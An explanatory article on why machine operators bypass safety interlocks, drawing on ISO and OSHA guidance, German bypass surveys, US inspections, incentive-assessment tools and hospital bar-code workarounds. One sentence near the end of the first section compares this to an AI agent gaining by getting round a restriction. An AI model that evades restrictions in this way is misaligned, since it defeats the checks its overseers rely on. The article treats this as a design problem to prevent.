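# Why operators bypass safety interlocks, and designs that remove the reason

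## What an interlock does and what counts as bypassing it

A safety interlock is a device that lets a machine or process run only while a specified safe condition holds. On a factory machine, that condition is usually a closed guard door. The door switch in a microwave oven is a household example. Interlocks are one type of safeguard, a term for any guard or protective device that keeps people away from a hazard or stops the hazard when they approach.

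Operators sometimes deliberately disable the interlocks that protect them, which engineers call bypassing. Most mean no harm. They may need to clear a jammed part or set a tool, for example, and the interlock is in the way.

### One interlock, step by step

On a cutting machine guarded by a hinged door, for example, the door carries a small part called the actuator, which may be a cam, a shaped tongue, a magnet or a radio tag. A position switch sits beside it on the frame. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024), the international standard on interlocks for guards, treats the two as parts of one interlocking device, which signals to the machine's control system whether the door is closed.

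When a workpiece jams and the operator opens the door, the actuator moves away from the switch. The switch changes state, typically by opening an electrical contact. This change is the stop command, so the control system cuts power to the drive and the moving parts come to rest. The start button has no effect while the door is open.

When the operator clears the jam and shuts the door, the contact closes again. *Introduction » Guards*, guidance from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), warns that putting a guard back should not restart the machine by itself. Somebody has to reset the circuit and press start, preferably after checking that no one else has a hand inside.

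Designers try to build interlocks so that a fault stops the machine. If an open contact stops the machine, a broken wire or a loss of power has the same effect as an open door. In some switches, the opening door forces the contacts apart through rigid parts, so the stop does not depend on a spring.

Cutting the power is not always enough, because a heavy spindle can keep turning and an operator who opened the door at once would reach a moving blade. For such machines, ISO describes guard locking, which holds the door shut until the danger has passed. This is safer, but it makes the operator wait before opening the door.

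Some plants use trapped keys instead, often where a person can walk inside the guarded area. The operator switches the machine off by turning a key, which can then be removed and used to unlock the gate. The key stays trapped in the gate's lock while the gate is open, so nobody can switch the machine back on until the gate is shut. Some versions also release a second key, which the person inside keeps as protection against an unexpected start.

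### Guards, protective devices and process trips

A fixed guard, the simplest safeguard, is a permanent barrier of sheet metal, mesh or plastic with no switch. OSHA usually prefers it to every other type because so little in it can go wrong. But it can block the operator's view of the work, and workers often have to remove it to adjust or repair the machine. They can open a movable guard with an interlock to clear a jam without spending time on dismantling, but this type needs careful adjustment and maintenance.

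Protective devices dispense with the barrier, or with most of it. The commonest is the light curtain, a field of light beams in front of the danger area. When any part of the body breaks the field, the machine brakes. A light curtain does nothing to slow the hand down, so it suits only machines that can stop before the hand arrives. As OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* explains, its position depends on how long the machine takes to stop and how fast a hand can travel. In its barest form the sum is

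minimum distance = hand speed × stopping time.

Suppose a hand moves at 1.6 metres a second and a press needs a quarter of a second to stop. The hand covers 40 centimetres in that time, so the beams have to be at least 40 centimetres from the danger point, and designers add a margin to that. The operator therefore has to stand further from the work if the press stops slowly.

A two-hand control requires the operator to press two buttons at once and hold them down while the machine closes, which keeps both hands in a known place at a safe distance. It does not protect anyone else, such as a colleague standing next to the press.

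In a chemical plant or power station, the hazard is often a pressure, temperature or liquid level, and there may be no door to monitor. The equivalent safeguard is a trip, an automatic shutdown triggered by a protection system (called a scram in a nuclear reactor). A sensor measures the pressure, and a logic unit compares the reading with a set limit. If the reading is past the limit, an actuator moves the plant to a safe state, for instance by closing a valve. Engineers may install three sensors and require two to agree, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

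Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip acts after the process has passed a limit. An interlock in a process plant blocks a control action that could cause trouble, such as opening a valve at the wrong moment. An interlock releases itself once conditions are right again, whereas a trip should normally stay tripped until a person resets it.

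Operators often don't know why a trip has occurred. *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres into a compartment. The flow stops at 3,400 litres, and he realises that the overfill protection has acted. The compartment may already have been partly full, although he looked at the sight glasses before he began, or the probe may be faulty, or the pump may have failed. He can't tell which without further checks, and the danger is that he will override the protection and carry on without making them.

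### What counts as a bypass

If the driver does that, he has bypassed a safeguard, which means he has made it ineffective so that work continues without its protection. The standards call this "defeat" and German reports call it "manipulation". *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a report for the German accident insurers, uses the word to mean that someone has deliberately disabled a protective device. The ISO definition adds foreseeability. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" actions that put an interlock out of use, so that people run the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the protection it needs. This matters because an action that a designer could have foreseen is partly the designer's responsibility.

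*Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body, distinguishes temporary from permanent bypasses. A fitter may disable a door switch for ten minutes to watch a tool move and then restore it, or the switch may stay disabled for months. The longer bypass is more dangerous both because it exposes people for longer and because workers on later shifts may still trust that opening the door stops the machine.

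A safeguard can also be out of action in three other situations that are not bypasses in this sense.

An interlock can fail because its switches and sensors wear out. The failure may stay hidden, because a trip that hasn't been triggered looks the same whether it works or not. Engineers find such failures with a proof test, in which they make the system act on purpose. For systems that seldom have to act, HSE's rule of thumb is to test at intervals of about a tenth of the average time between failures. A trip that fails once in twenty years on average would need a test about every two years.

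Another is an oversight. A technician disconnects a sensor for one of those tests and forgets to reconnect it. The plant is as unprotected as if the technician had left the sensor disconnected on purpose, but nobody gained from it.

The last is the authorised bypass, which managers permit in advance, for a set time, with other protection in its place. Plants need these for repairs, for example. HSE expects a procedure specifying who may authorise an override and how the plant will secure, record, monitor and reset it. A bypass is not authorised if a supervisor merely tolerates it, or if it stays in place after its permitted time has run out.

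### Errors and violations

The technician forgot the sensor, while the fitter disabled the switch. Safety specialists have separate words for these actions, which need different remedies. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* defines an error as an unintended action or decision that departed from an accepted standard and led to a bad outcome. Errors include slips (pressing the wrong button), lapses (forgetting a step) and mistakes (doing the wrong thing believing it to be right). In the guidance's example of a mistake, an operator ignored a tank's high-level alarms because he knew that filling took about half an hour and thought the tank could not be full yet. Nobody had told him that the inlet pipe was now wider, and the tank overflowed.

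A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), the psychologist James Reason stresses that people who commit violations intend the departure but, except in sabotage, not the harm. HSE likewise describes most violations as well-meaning attempts to get a job done efficiently. It also cautions that when someone makes a mistake because they never learned the safe procedure, investigators often treat it as a violation.

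Reason describes four types.

- **Routine** violations are habitual short cuts. Seen from above, a city park has the paths that the architect laid out and also the muddy tracks that people have worn across the grass on the way to the station. Such habits grow where the official way is clumsy and hardly anyone punishes a breach or rewards compliance.
- **Situational** violations happen when the job cannot be done within the rules. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. Some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were squeezed, which happened only at the moment of contact. The only immediate way to join those wagons was to be between them, and shunters died there every year.
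- **Optimising** violations serve some purpose other than the task. A driver who wants to get from one town to another may also want to enjoy the speed.
- **Exceptional** violations belong to rare and unfamiliar events. Two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into a pit and collapses from poisonous gas. The other has learned to stay out and radio for help, but jumps in after him.

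HSE leaves out the optimising type, which Reason himself treats more as a reminder that people pursue several goals at once than as a separate type. One type can also turn into another. A worker breaks a rule because the job requires it, finds the new way easier, and keeps using it when the job no longer requires it. The fitter with the door switch could go from a situational violation to a routine one in a week.

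The shunters' case has a more general explanation. After each accident, managers tend to add a rule forbidding whatever somebody did just before it. The rules permit fewer actions each year, but the work still requires the same ones. Eventually the rules forbid something the work requires, and even a conscientious worker has to choose between following the rules and doing the job.

A violation is a knowing breach of a rule, whether or not the rule is a good one, so it isn't always the wrong choice. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, the emergency procedure sent people to the accommodation area near the top, which lay in the path of the later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died. A group of divers ignored the instruction, climbed down, and survived.

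### The barrier or the wish

Errors and violations need different remedies. Better labels and layouts help prevent slips, but a fitter who bypasses an interlock already knows which switch he is disabling and expects to gain something by it.

Reason reports a study that is relevant to dealing with operators who bypass interlocks, though it covered rules in general. In 1996 Verschuur, Hudson and Parker tested two explanations of rule-breaking on 182 operators of a North Sea platform. The first used four factors: how likely people thought they were to break a rule, whether they saw a better way to work, how skilled they felt, and how well the work had been planned. Together these accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in violating. The second explanation, that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for 20 per cent, and adding it to the first raised the total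 only to 67. The 64 per cent somewhat overstates the strength of the first explanation, since a person's own forecast of breaking a rule is very close to what the study set out to predict. Even so, the small contribution of detection and punishment is hard to dismiss.

DGUV argues that when a machine's safeguard gets in the way of the work and people manipulate it as a result, the manufacturer should have foreseen this at the design stage. In an amendment to the first edition of its interlock standard, ISO (2007) wrote of "removing the foreseeable reason" for attempts to defeat an interlock, for example by giving the machine special operating modes for awkward tasks. The current edition has a clause headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", which also contains measures to make defeat harder.

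A designer who expects people to bypass a safeguard can strengthen the barrier or remove the wish to get past it. Designers of AI systems face the same choice, because an AI agent working towards a goal may also gain by getting round a restriction. Some would rather build an AI that has no such wish, an aim that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the non-adversarial principle.

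## How often safeguards are bypassed and during which tasks

German accident statistics have no code for a bypassed safeguard, and operators can often undo a bypass before an inspector arrives. The best-known figures therefore come from asking people who work in factories or inspect them, mostly in two German surveys done more than fifteen years apart. Interviews in Britain and inspections in the United States provide a partial check on these figures.

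### The two German surveys

Apfeld and colleagues did the first survey for HVBG, a predecessor of DGUV. They decided against inspecting every plant because the metalworking insurers alone had about 133,000 member firms, and checking them all would have tied up the inspectors for years. Inspections would also have worked only if firms let the inspectors see the machines as they normally ran.

In spring and summer 2004, the researchers collected a short questionnaire from 940 people, many of them attending courses at the insurers' training centres. About 65% were inspectors or firms' own safety specialists, and the rest were other course participants from plants and management. On average, respondents estimated that 14% of the safeguards on machines were permanently bypassed and 23% temporarily, for a total of 37%.

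Inspectors used a longer questionnaire to record actual cases when they found a bypass on a routine visit or when staff pointed one out. They collected 202 cases this way, although they completed only about 31% of the forms on the spot.

The later survey ran from 2020 to 2022, and its results appeared in February 2024 as DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. It had sixteen questions and took less than five minutes. DGUV advertised it at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media, and 839 people took part, most of them safety professionals. This time the question was about machines. On average, respondents thought that 10% of machines had a permanently bypassed safeguard and 17.2% a temporarily bypassed one, or 27.2% together. The averages differed a good deal between groups of respondents:

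| Respondents from | Machines with a bypassed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Wood and metal | 39.6% |
| Energy, textiles, electrical and media products | 23.6% |
| Raw materials and chemicals | 22.4% |
| Firms with fewer than 50 employees | 37.1% |
| Large firms (about 250 employees or more) | 23.1% |

Every other sector had fewer than 100 respondents, too few for a separate figure. IFA, the DGUV research institute that ran this survey, still calls the 2006 study the only systematic investigation of the subject.

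### Why 37% and 27% do not show a decline

The drop from 37% to 27% does not show that bypassing became less common, because the earlier figure is for metalworking and the later one is for all sectors, including some where bypassing seems to be rarer. The closest match in the later survey is the 39.6% figure for wood and metal, which is slightly higher than 37%.

The two figures also use different units, which skews the comparison the other way. Suppose a workshop has 100 machines with three safeguards each, and workers have bypassed 111 of the 300 safeguards, or 37%. The number of affected machines could be anywhere from 37, if all three safeguards are bypassed on each, to 100, if the bypasses are spread as widely as possible. So where machines have equal numbers of safeguards, the share of machines affected is at least as high as the share of safeguards bypassed, and usually higher. In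 2004, 37% of safeguards could have meant half the machines in metalworking or more, in which case 39.6% of machines would be a real improvement.

It is also possible that the respondents in 2004 ignored the distinction and were thinking of machines. HVBG's own press release, which DGUV still carries, reported the 37% of safeguards as at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines.

Survey results also depend on who responds. In Apfeld and colleagues' detailed results, the inspectors' two averages add up to 38% and the in-house safety specialists' to 32%. A different mix of the two groups could therefore shift a survey's result by several percentage points, even if nothing changed in the factories.

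In the DGUV survey, 57.3% of respondents thought that bypassing had declined over the past ten years, 18.5% thought it had increased, and the rest saw no change. This is the best evidence of a decline, but it relies on respondents' memories, and about 23% of them had less than ten years' professional experience.

### How far to trust the estimates

Estimates in 2004 varied widely. The average for permanent bypasses was 14%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 14.5 percentage points. For temporary bypasses, the average was 23% and the standard deviation 20 points. With some 900 answers, the average for permanent bypasses is statistically precise to within about a point. But the answers are guesses, and if safety staff as a group tend to guess too high or too low, asking more of them won't correct the error.

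The estimates may contain errors in both directions, and nobody knows which error is larger. People who have dealt with a bypass, or with an accident that followed one, are probably more willing to fill in a survey about bypassing, especially one they find through an advertisement. But operators also conceal bypasses. Respondents in the 2006 study judged that about 90% of the bypasses examined could be undone quickly, so a safety officer walking round the plant may see only some of them.

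The surveys are still good evidence that bypassing is common. Hundreds of safety professionals estimated, on average, that safeguards are bypassed on more than one machine in ten. Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than the overall level, because a respondent who exaggerates how often people bypass door interlocks will probably exaggerate for light curtains too.

### Which safeguards people bypass

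In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors. For fixed guards, 32.1% of respondents said so, and for protective devices such as light curtains and two-hand controls, 14.9% did. DGUV suggests that workers find protective devices less of a hindrance.

The 202 cases fit this pattern. The inspectors recorded 279 bypassed safeguards, of which 117 were electromechanical position switches, the type that often monitors a guard door. Only five were light barriers or light curtains. This count alone proves little, since factories may have far more door switches than light curtains. The later survey partly avoids this problem because respondents reported how often people bypassed each kind.

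Typically someone had unscrewed the actuator from the door and left it plugged into the switch, bridged the switch electrically, or removed the switch. About three-quarters of the bypasses needed no specially made or purchased tool or key, and bypassing took 12 minutes on average. Of the machines whose year of manufacture the inspectors knew, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so they were less than ten years old at the time.

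### Fault clearing, setting and automatic running

When asked which tasks most often led to bypassing, 63.3% of the later respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearing, 52.1% named setting and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. In all three kinds of task, workers often need to watch the moving parts closely.

The 2004 questionnaire gave a similar order. It asked each respondent to tick three of fifteen tasks and operating modes. Of 939 people, 423 ticked clearing faults on the machine, 372 setting, 331 clearing faults in the flow of work, and 279 changing tools or converting the machine. Only 143 ticked automatic running, in which the machine produces parts by itself.

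In the cases found in plants, setting was again near the top with 101 mentions, but automatic running had 100. Testing programs came next with 55, while the two kinds of fault clearing had only 23 and 32.

Apfeld and colleagues point out that the categories overlap, because faults usually occur during automatic running and an inspector could tick either. They also found that workers who had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task left it bypassed during automatic running in 69% of cases.

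The way inspectors find bypasses probably adds to the difference. If an operator disables a switch for ten minutes a week to clear a jam, an inspector who arrives at a random moment in a 40-hour week has about a 0.4% chance of catching it. If the switch stays disabled for months, the inspector can find it on any visit. The 202 cases therefore include too many long-lasting bypasses and too few of the brief ones that safety staff had in mind when they put fault clearing first. Bypasses made in software are also under-represented, because they are harder for an inspector to see.

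Among machines whose safeguards were bypassed for automatic running or for setting, about 30 to 40% had no safe way to do that work without a bypass.

### Machine tools in Britain

British research links bypassing to some of the same tasks. For HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, researchers interviewed people who work with computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut metal by following a program. Operators, supervisors and managers described bypassing as the norm. They associated it with setting, proving (the first cautious run of a new program), removing swarf (metal chips) and deburring (smoothing the rough edges left by cutting). Proving corresponds to program testing, which came third in the German cases.

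HSE warns that the research was small and its findings may not apply to the whole engineering industry. Procter, who runs a company that makes guards, describes it in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* as a qualitative study of a few small and medium-sized firms. Procter also reports that interlocks seemed easier to bypass on older machines and on "semi-CNC" ones, such as manual machines with computer control added later. The German cases show that bypassing happens on newer machines too.

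In HSE's experience, bypassing often recurs within the same organisations, and some anecdotal evidence suggests that operators continue despite enforcement (Dyson, *Machinery interlock standard changes*, 2015). Individual prosecutions confirm that bypassing happens but don't show how often. For example, an engineering firm in north-east England was fined after an HSE inspector found that someone had deliberately defeated door interlocks on its CNC machines for production reasons (SHP, *Safety guards were "deliberately defeated", court hears*, 2015).

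### A count by inspection in the United States

The closest thing to a direct count of bypassed safeguards comes from the United States. For *National Machine Guarding Program* (2015), Parker, Yamin and colleagues trained insurance company safety consultants to inspect machines in 221 metal firms with 3 to 150 employees. Software picked the machines at random, usually twelve per firm, and the consultants checked 2,632 during 2012 and 2013. They gave a safeguard a "yes" only if they saw it in place and judged that it was protective enough and met the applicable standards.

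On average, 33% of safeguards at the point of operation, where the tool meets the workpiece, were missing or inadequate. An earlier study of 40 firms in Minnesota found 38%. Both figures are close to the German 37%, but they measure something different. The consultants did not record whether a worker had removed a guard or the firm had never fitted one. They may also have passed some doors that looked sound but had a bridged switch.

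In the American inspections, CNC and screw machines did best, with 93% of their protective equipment in order, compared with 62% for milling, drilling and boring machines. In Germany, however, machining centres and CNC lathes and mills made up about half of the bypass cases. A modern machining centre usually comes with an interlocked door, whereas an old drill press may have no interlock to bypass.

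In the study by Parker and colleagues, the two insurers recruited eligible clients who were willing to take part, so the firms were not a random sample and may have taken more interest in safety than most. At three firms, pairs of consultants inspected the same machines without conferring, and their findings agreed well.

### How many accidents follow a bypass

The figure that people quote most often is that bypassing causes a quarter of machine accidents. It comes from the 2004 questionnaire, where the average answer was 24.8%, with a standard deviation almost as large. DGUV (2021) repeats the estimate of about a quarter and infers that several thousand accidents a year happen on machines with bypassed safeguards. (A table in Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, also gives 34% for accidents, but this is a labelling error. In the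 full results, 34% is the estimated share of firms that tolerate bypassing.)

The insurers' own statistics allow a rough check of the estimate that bypassing causes a quarter of all machine accidents. From 1996 to 2000, the insurers recorded 676,690 non-fatal accidents on machines, 41% of which happened while someone was operating or controlling the machine. If the estimate is right and all the accidents caused by bypassing happened during operation, they would make up about 60% of the accidents in that category. A share that large is possible, but opinions are weak evidence for it.

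Inspectors also asked about past accidents on the 202 machines in the case study and recorded 27 accidents and 13 near accidents, not all of them caused by bypassing. There was no comparison group of similar machines with working safeguards, so we can't tell how many there would have been without bypassing.

In the later survey, 25.7% of respondents said that a bypass had led to an accident in their company or one they supervised, and 27.1% said that one had led to a near accident. The 25.7% is a share of respondents, not of accidents, so it should not be confused with the older figure of a quarter. It would include a respondent whose large firm had one such accident in thirty years.

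American employers had to report injuries at the point of operation of mechanical power presses, which stamp or bend metal. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.217(g) Mechanical Power Press Point of Operation Injury Reports* lists "no safety used" as the cause in 16 of 51 reports from the last months of 1994 and in 28 of 127 from 1995. Accidental starts of the press were a more common cause in both periods. "No safety used" could mean that an operator had disabled a safeguard or that the employer had never provided one.

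## How a safeguard gives its user a reason to bypass it

The incentive to bypass a safeguard is what the operator gains on a given task by working without it, so it changes with the task. An operator may leave a guard door's switch alone for most of a shift and then disable it when the machine jams. The gain is usually time, a better view of the work or less effort. On some machines, the operator can't do the task at all with the safeguard working.

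### Time, view and effort

In their 2004 survey, Apfeld and colleagues asked the 940 respondents to explain in their own words why people bypass safeguards. About 43% of the reasons concerned time. DGUV's full report on the survey divides these into working faster (22%), pressure of time or targets (14%) and raising output (7%). Convenience was also among the most common reasons.

Most of these respondents were safety staff explaining other people's behaviour. The 202 cases from factory visits are more direct evidence. When inspectors asked what the bypass was good for, the most common answers were a faster process (23%) and a better view of the process. The report puts the share for a better view at about a quarter in one chapter and 12% in another, perhaps because the chapters group the answers differently. Smaller numbers mentioned quicker fault clearing, easier movement or quicker setting,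 and about 9% said that the work required the bypass.

An interlocked guard causes many short delays, such as the wait for the guard to unlock and the reset after each jam. Disabling the interlock lets the operator reach in without waiting. The guard can also block the operator's view, which matters most during setting, when the operator needs to see exactly where the tool meets the metal.

The inspectors' forms also included ratings of how much the safeguard hindered the work, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). The average was 2.6 for a restricted view and about 2.0 each for a slower pace and for interruptions. Only the rating for the view is above the midpoint of the scale. A safeguard could get a modest rating if it made one task very difficult and didn't affect the others, and that one task is enough reason for somebody to bypass it.

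### Tasks the designer left out

DGUV's report gives an example from CNC lathes. Operators sometimes polish a turned part with emery cloth, or let the tool just scratch the surface to find its position. The setting mode, which is meant for manual work, turns the spindle too slowly for either job, so operators bypass the safeguard and run the machine in automatic mode. This is one reason so many of the German bypass cases occurred in automatic mode, when an operator should have little to do by hand.

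Many machines had no safe provision for the manual work that operators had to do. This was true of 60 of the 100 machines with a safeguard bypassed in automatic running, and 63 of the 82 with one bypassed in special modes such as setting. These shares are well above the 30 to 40% in the report's overview, and the two chapters may have treated unanswered questions differently. Even on the lower figure, operators of about a third of the machines had to choose between bypassing the safeguard and not doing the job, much like the British Rail shunters with their short couplings.

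A bypass also hides a machine's poor design from the people who could fix it. While operators can clear faults quickly with the safeguard disabled, nobody tells the firm's buyer about the problem, so the buyer has nothing to complain to the manufacturer about. In nearly a third of the German cases, the firm had not complained even though the machine's safety design was faulty.

### The IFA matrix

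Designers can look for these incentives before anyone builds the machine. IFA developed an assessment matrix for this purpose, and ISO includes the method in its interlock standard. The assessor takes one safeguard at a time and lists every task that people do inside the area it protects, including the occasional ones such as cleaning. For each task, the assessor records

- the operating modes in which the operator may do it,
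- whether the operator can do it in those modes without a bypass, and
- what the operator would gain from a bypass, and how much.

For the lathe, the row for polishing would show that the operator is allowed to polish in setting mode but can't, because the spindle is too slow. Anyone who has to polish a part will then need a bypass, so there is little point in estimating its benefits.

When a task is possible but awkward with a safeguard in place, whether operators bypass it depends on the benefits. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, Tomei (2012), a Canadian safety engineer, asks about eleven of them. A bypass might make the job easier, faster or more precise. It might let the operator see or hear the process better, walk less, use less force or move more freely. It might also increase the machine's capacity, improve the flow of material or avoid interruptions. Tomei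 recommends scoring each benefit and also checking the total, because several small benefits can add up to a strong incentive.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) describes three possible results of the assessment. The design may be acceptable, or the designer may have to improve it. The intermediate result is that a bypass would bring some benefit, and the designer should then check whether a more practical safeguard is possible. DGUV regards machines with a high incentive to bypass as unsafe and says firms must not operate them.

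IFA now offers the matrix as a web application. DGUV's *MaSeM* recommends that only people who know how to operate the machine fill in the matrix, because the result depends on which tasks they list and how they grade the benefits. If a designer doesn't know that lathe operators polish with emery cloth, they will leave that task out and the lathe will pass the assessment. The matrix also can't show whether anyone will actually bypass the safeguard. Haghighi and colleagues point out that this also depends on things a designer can't know, such as stress and management's attitudes.

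### Seventy-two incentives and four companies

Haghighi and colleagues therefore made a tool for machines already in use. They collected 72 incentives for bypassing safeguards from a literature review. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020) sorts these into ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine or its safeguards, and corporate climate. Some are general, such as time pressure, while others are specific to certain tasks. For example, a program may restart from the beginning whenever the operator stops the machine to remove metal chips, or the operator may have to remove and refit a guard every time a part needs lubricating. The list also includes false alarms and needless stops, although no one in the four companies that tried the tool marked them.

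For each activity on a machine, a safety practitioner records whether people already bypass the safeguard, have a reason to but don't, or have no reason to. The practitioner then marks every incentive as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant one, and a spreadsheet assigns one of four levels. If people already bypass the safeguard, the level is "high" when at least half the incentives present are significant, and "significant" otherwise. If people don't bypass it, the level is "moderate" when they have some incentive to and "low" when they have none.

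The term "levels of probability" overstates what the tool can do. The two upper levels apply only where the practitioner already knows about a bypass, so the tool can't predict one there. It is more useful for deciding which bypass to deal with first and working out what is causing it.

Five practitioners applied the tool to 18 machines and 37 activities at four companies in Quebec, with between 60 and 700 employees. People bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities. This is no measure of how common bypassing is, because the companies chose the machines and concentrated on activities where they knew or suspected that it happened. The interesting result is what the practitioners marked for those 20 activities:

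| Incentive | Activities (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Bypassing makes the work easier | 18 |
| The task requires removing the safeguard | 17 |
| The safeguard reduces the view | 11 |
| Bypassing saves time | 11 |
| Bypassing is a habit | 11 |
| The safeguard is easy to disable | 11 |
| Managers order, tolerate or ignore bypassing | 11 |
| People underestimate or overlook the risk | 9 |

The second row is the design gap described earlier, which was present in 17 of the 20 cases. One wire-drawing machine shows how much bypassing depends on the task. Its interlocked guard got in the way of four activities, but the practitioner reported a bypass in only one, when workers dismantled, adjusted or cleaned the sections behind the guard.

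The exact counts are less reliable, because they partly reflect who filled in the form. At the paper company, the practitioner marked only convenience and necessity for six of eight activities. At the horticultural company, the practitioner marked more than forty incentives for one activity, inspecting the top of a press. Nobody is likely to have forty separate reasons for bypassing one interlock. The practitioners could consult operators but did not have to, and several incentives, such as habit, required them to judge what goes on in someone else's mind.

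### Experiments on the cost of complying

All of this evidence rests on people's beliefs about why operators bypass safeguards. An experimenter can instead change how inconvenient a safety instruction is to follow and see whether behaviour changes.

In *Warning compliance*, McKenna (1988) varied how much trouble it took to follow a warning during a chemistry exercise. The warning told participants to wear a safety mask and gloves, and fewer complied when doing so took more trouble. She also found that one other person's example could raise or lower compliance, whether complying took a little trouble or a lot. Wogalter, Allison and McKenna published a journal article on the same two factors the following year.

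*Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) reports three further studies. The researchers first measured how often people complied when doing so was easy and when it was difficult. They then added someone secretly working for the experimenter, who either used the protective equipment or didn't. Participants tended to do the same. They also tended to follow the majority of a larger group, even when the group wasn't unanimous.

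These experiments show, as the surveys can't, that making a precaution more burdensome makes people less likely to take it. But they concern a warning, which a participant can ignore by doing nothing, whereas bypassing an interlock takes some work. The participants also had neither a production target nor years of experience with the task.

### Bar-code checks in hospitals

Before giving a drug, a hospital nurse scans the bar codes on the package and the patient's wristband. The system compares both with the prescription and alerts the nurse if they don't match. The check protects the patient, so a nurse who bypasses it does not put herself in danger.

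*Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) combined observation of nurses, interviews, a hospital's own analysis of possible failures, and records of overridden alerts. It covered five hospitals and nearly 308,000 medication administrations, according to *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* in Today's Hospitalist. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines.

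The researchers described 15 types of workaround and found 31 causes. Some bar codes were missing or unreadable, so the nurse could not do the check as designed but still had a patient waiting for a drug. In other cases the check was possible but unwelcome, such as when scanning the wristband meant waking a sleeping patient. These two kinds of cause correspond to the impossible and the awkward tasks in a factory.

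Override records miss nurses who never scan, because without a scan there is no alert to override. Observation gives a much higher figure. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues had observers accompany 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observers were recording. They used at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%). The most common kind was a departure from the procedure as a whole, such as not scanning. In a Norwegian study of 44 nurses, summarised in Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), observers also saw departures from policy in more than half of cases.

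Van der Veen and colleagues also found that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer. Odds are not the same as frequency, so if nurses with fewer patients used workarounds half the time, those with more would use them about 85% of the time. The nurses' experience made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that mainly beginners use workarounds.

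The effect of workload is less certain than the large number makes it look. The four hospitals averaged 4, 5, 6 and 7 patients per nurse, so the busiest wards were probably concentrated in two of them, which may also have had worse software or laxer rules. Still, the result is consistent with nurses skipping the scan to save time, because a nurse with seven patients has less time to spare than one with four.

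### Twelve jams a shift

The cost of a safeguard is immediate, whereas an accident may never come. A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. **The figures are illustrative and don't come from a real machine.**

Suppose a machine jams twelve times a shift. Clearing a jam takes four minutes with the interlock working and one minute with it bypassed, so bypassing saves

12 × (4 − 1) = 36 minutes a shift.

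Over 220 shifts a year, this comes to 132 hours, or more than three working weeks. The three-minute difference is the whole incentive. If operators could clear the machine safely in one minute, they would save no time by bypassing the safeguard.

Now suppose that one in every 100,000 bypassed clearings injures the operator. An operator who clears 12 × 220 = 2,640 jams a year has a yearly chance of injury of

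1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^2,640 ≈ 2.6%.

If an operator bypasses the interlock to clear 2,640 jams a year, and each bypass carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, the operator has about a 65% chance of at least one injury over forty years. That is a serious risk for one task in one job. But the average wait for an injury is about 38 years (100,000 ÷ 2,640), and 77% of operators would get through their first ten years unharmed. They would save time on every one of the 26,400 jams they cleared in those years.

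DGUV's report explains that people repeat what brings a reward, and that a dangerous act comes to seem harmless when it has no bad consequences. After a thousand times without an accident, people come to believe that accidents never happen. In the example, an operator clears a thousand jams in about four and a half months, and 99% of operators would do so without injury. If the risk were ten times as high, 90% still would. An operator can therefore learn very little from a thousand safe clearings about how dangerous the bypass is, although they must feel like a great deal of evidence.

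### How dangerous operators think it is

In the 202 German cases, operators rated the danger created by the bypass lower than the safety staff (inspectors and firms' safety specialists) did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), safety staff gave an average rating of 4.23 and operators 2.53. More than half of the safety staff chose one of the two highest ratings, compared with 9% of operators. Where both ratings were available, 121 of 178 operators gave the lower one.

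Almost 90% of the operators knew that they were working on a machine with a bypassed safeguard, but only 7% felt unsafe. Lüken and colleagues conclude that operators significantly underestimate the added danger.

They are probably right, although the gap may exaggerate the disagreement. The safety staff's scale on the form, which appears in DGUV's report, ran from no injury or a very slight one to death or permanent disability. It measured how bad an accident would be but not how likely. An inspector would give a high number to a press that could sever a hand, even if the accident were very unlikely, while an operator may have been thinking of how seldom anything goes wrong. An operator discussing a bypass with an inspector also has a reason to play it down.

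Operators and inspectors also see different numbers of injuries. With the figures from the jam example, a single operator would typically go decades without an injury, but a factory with fifty operators would have one about every nine months. An inspector who visits many factories would hear of several a year. The inspector could therefore be correct that the practice is dangerous even if the operator is also correct that the next clearing is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

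### Is bypassing rational?

Tomei argues that workers are rational and would not defeat a protective device unless they had something to gain. He makes the same argument about employers who allow it. This reasoning is useful in practice because it directs attention to the machine before anyone blames the operator. Tomei has at least twice had to review machines that their protective devices had made unusable.

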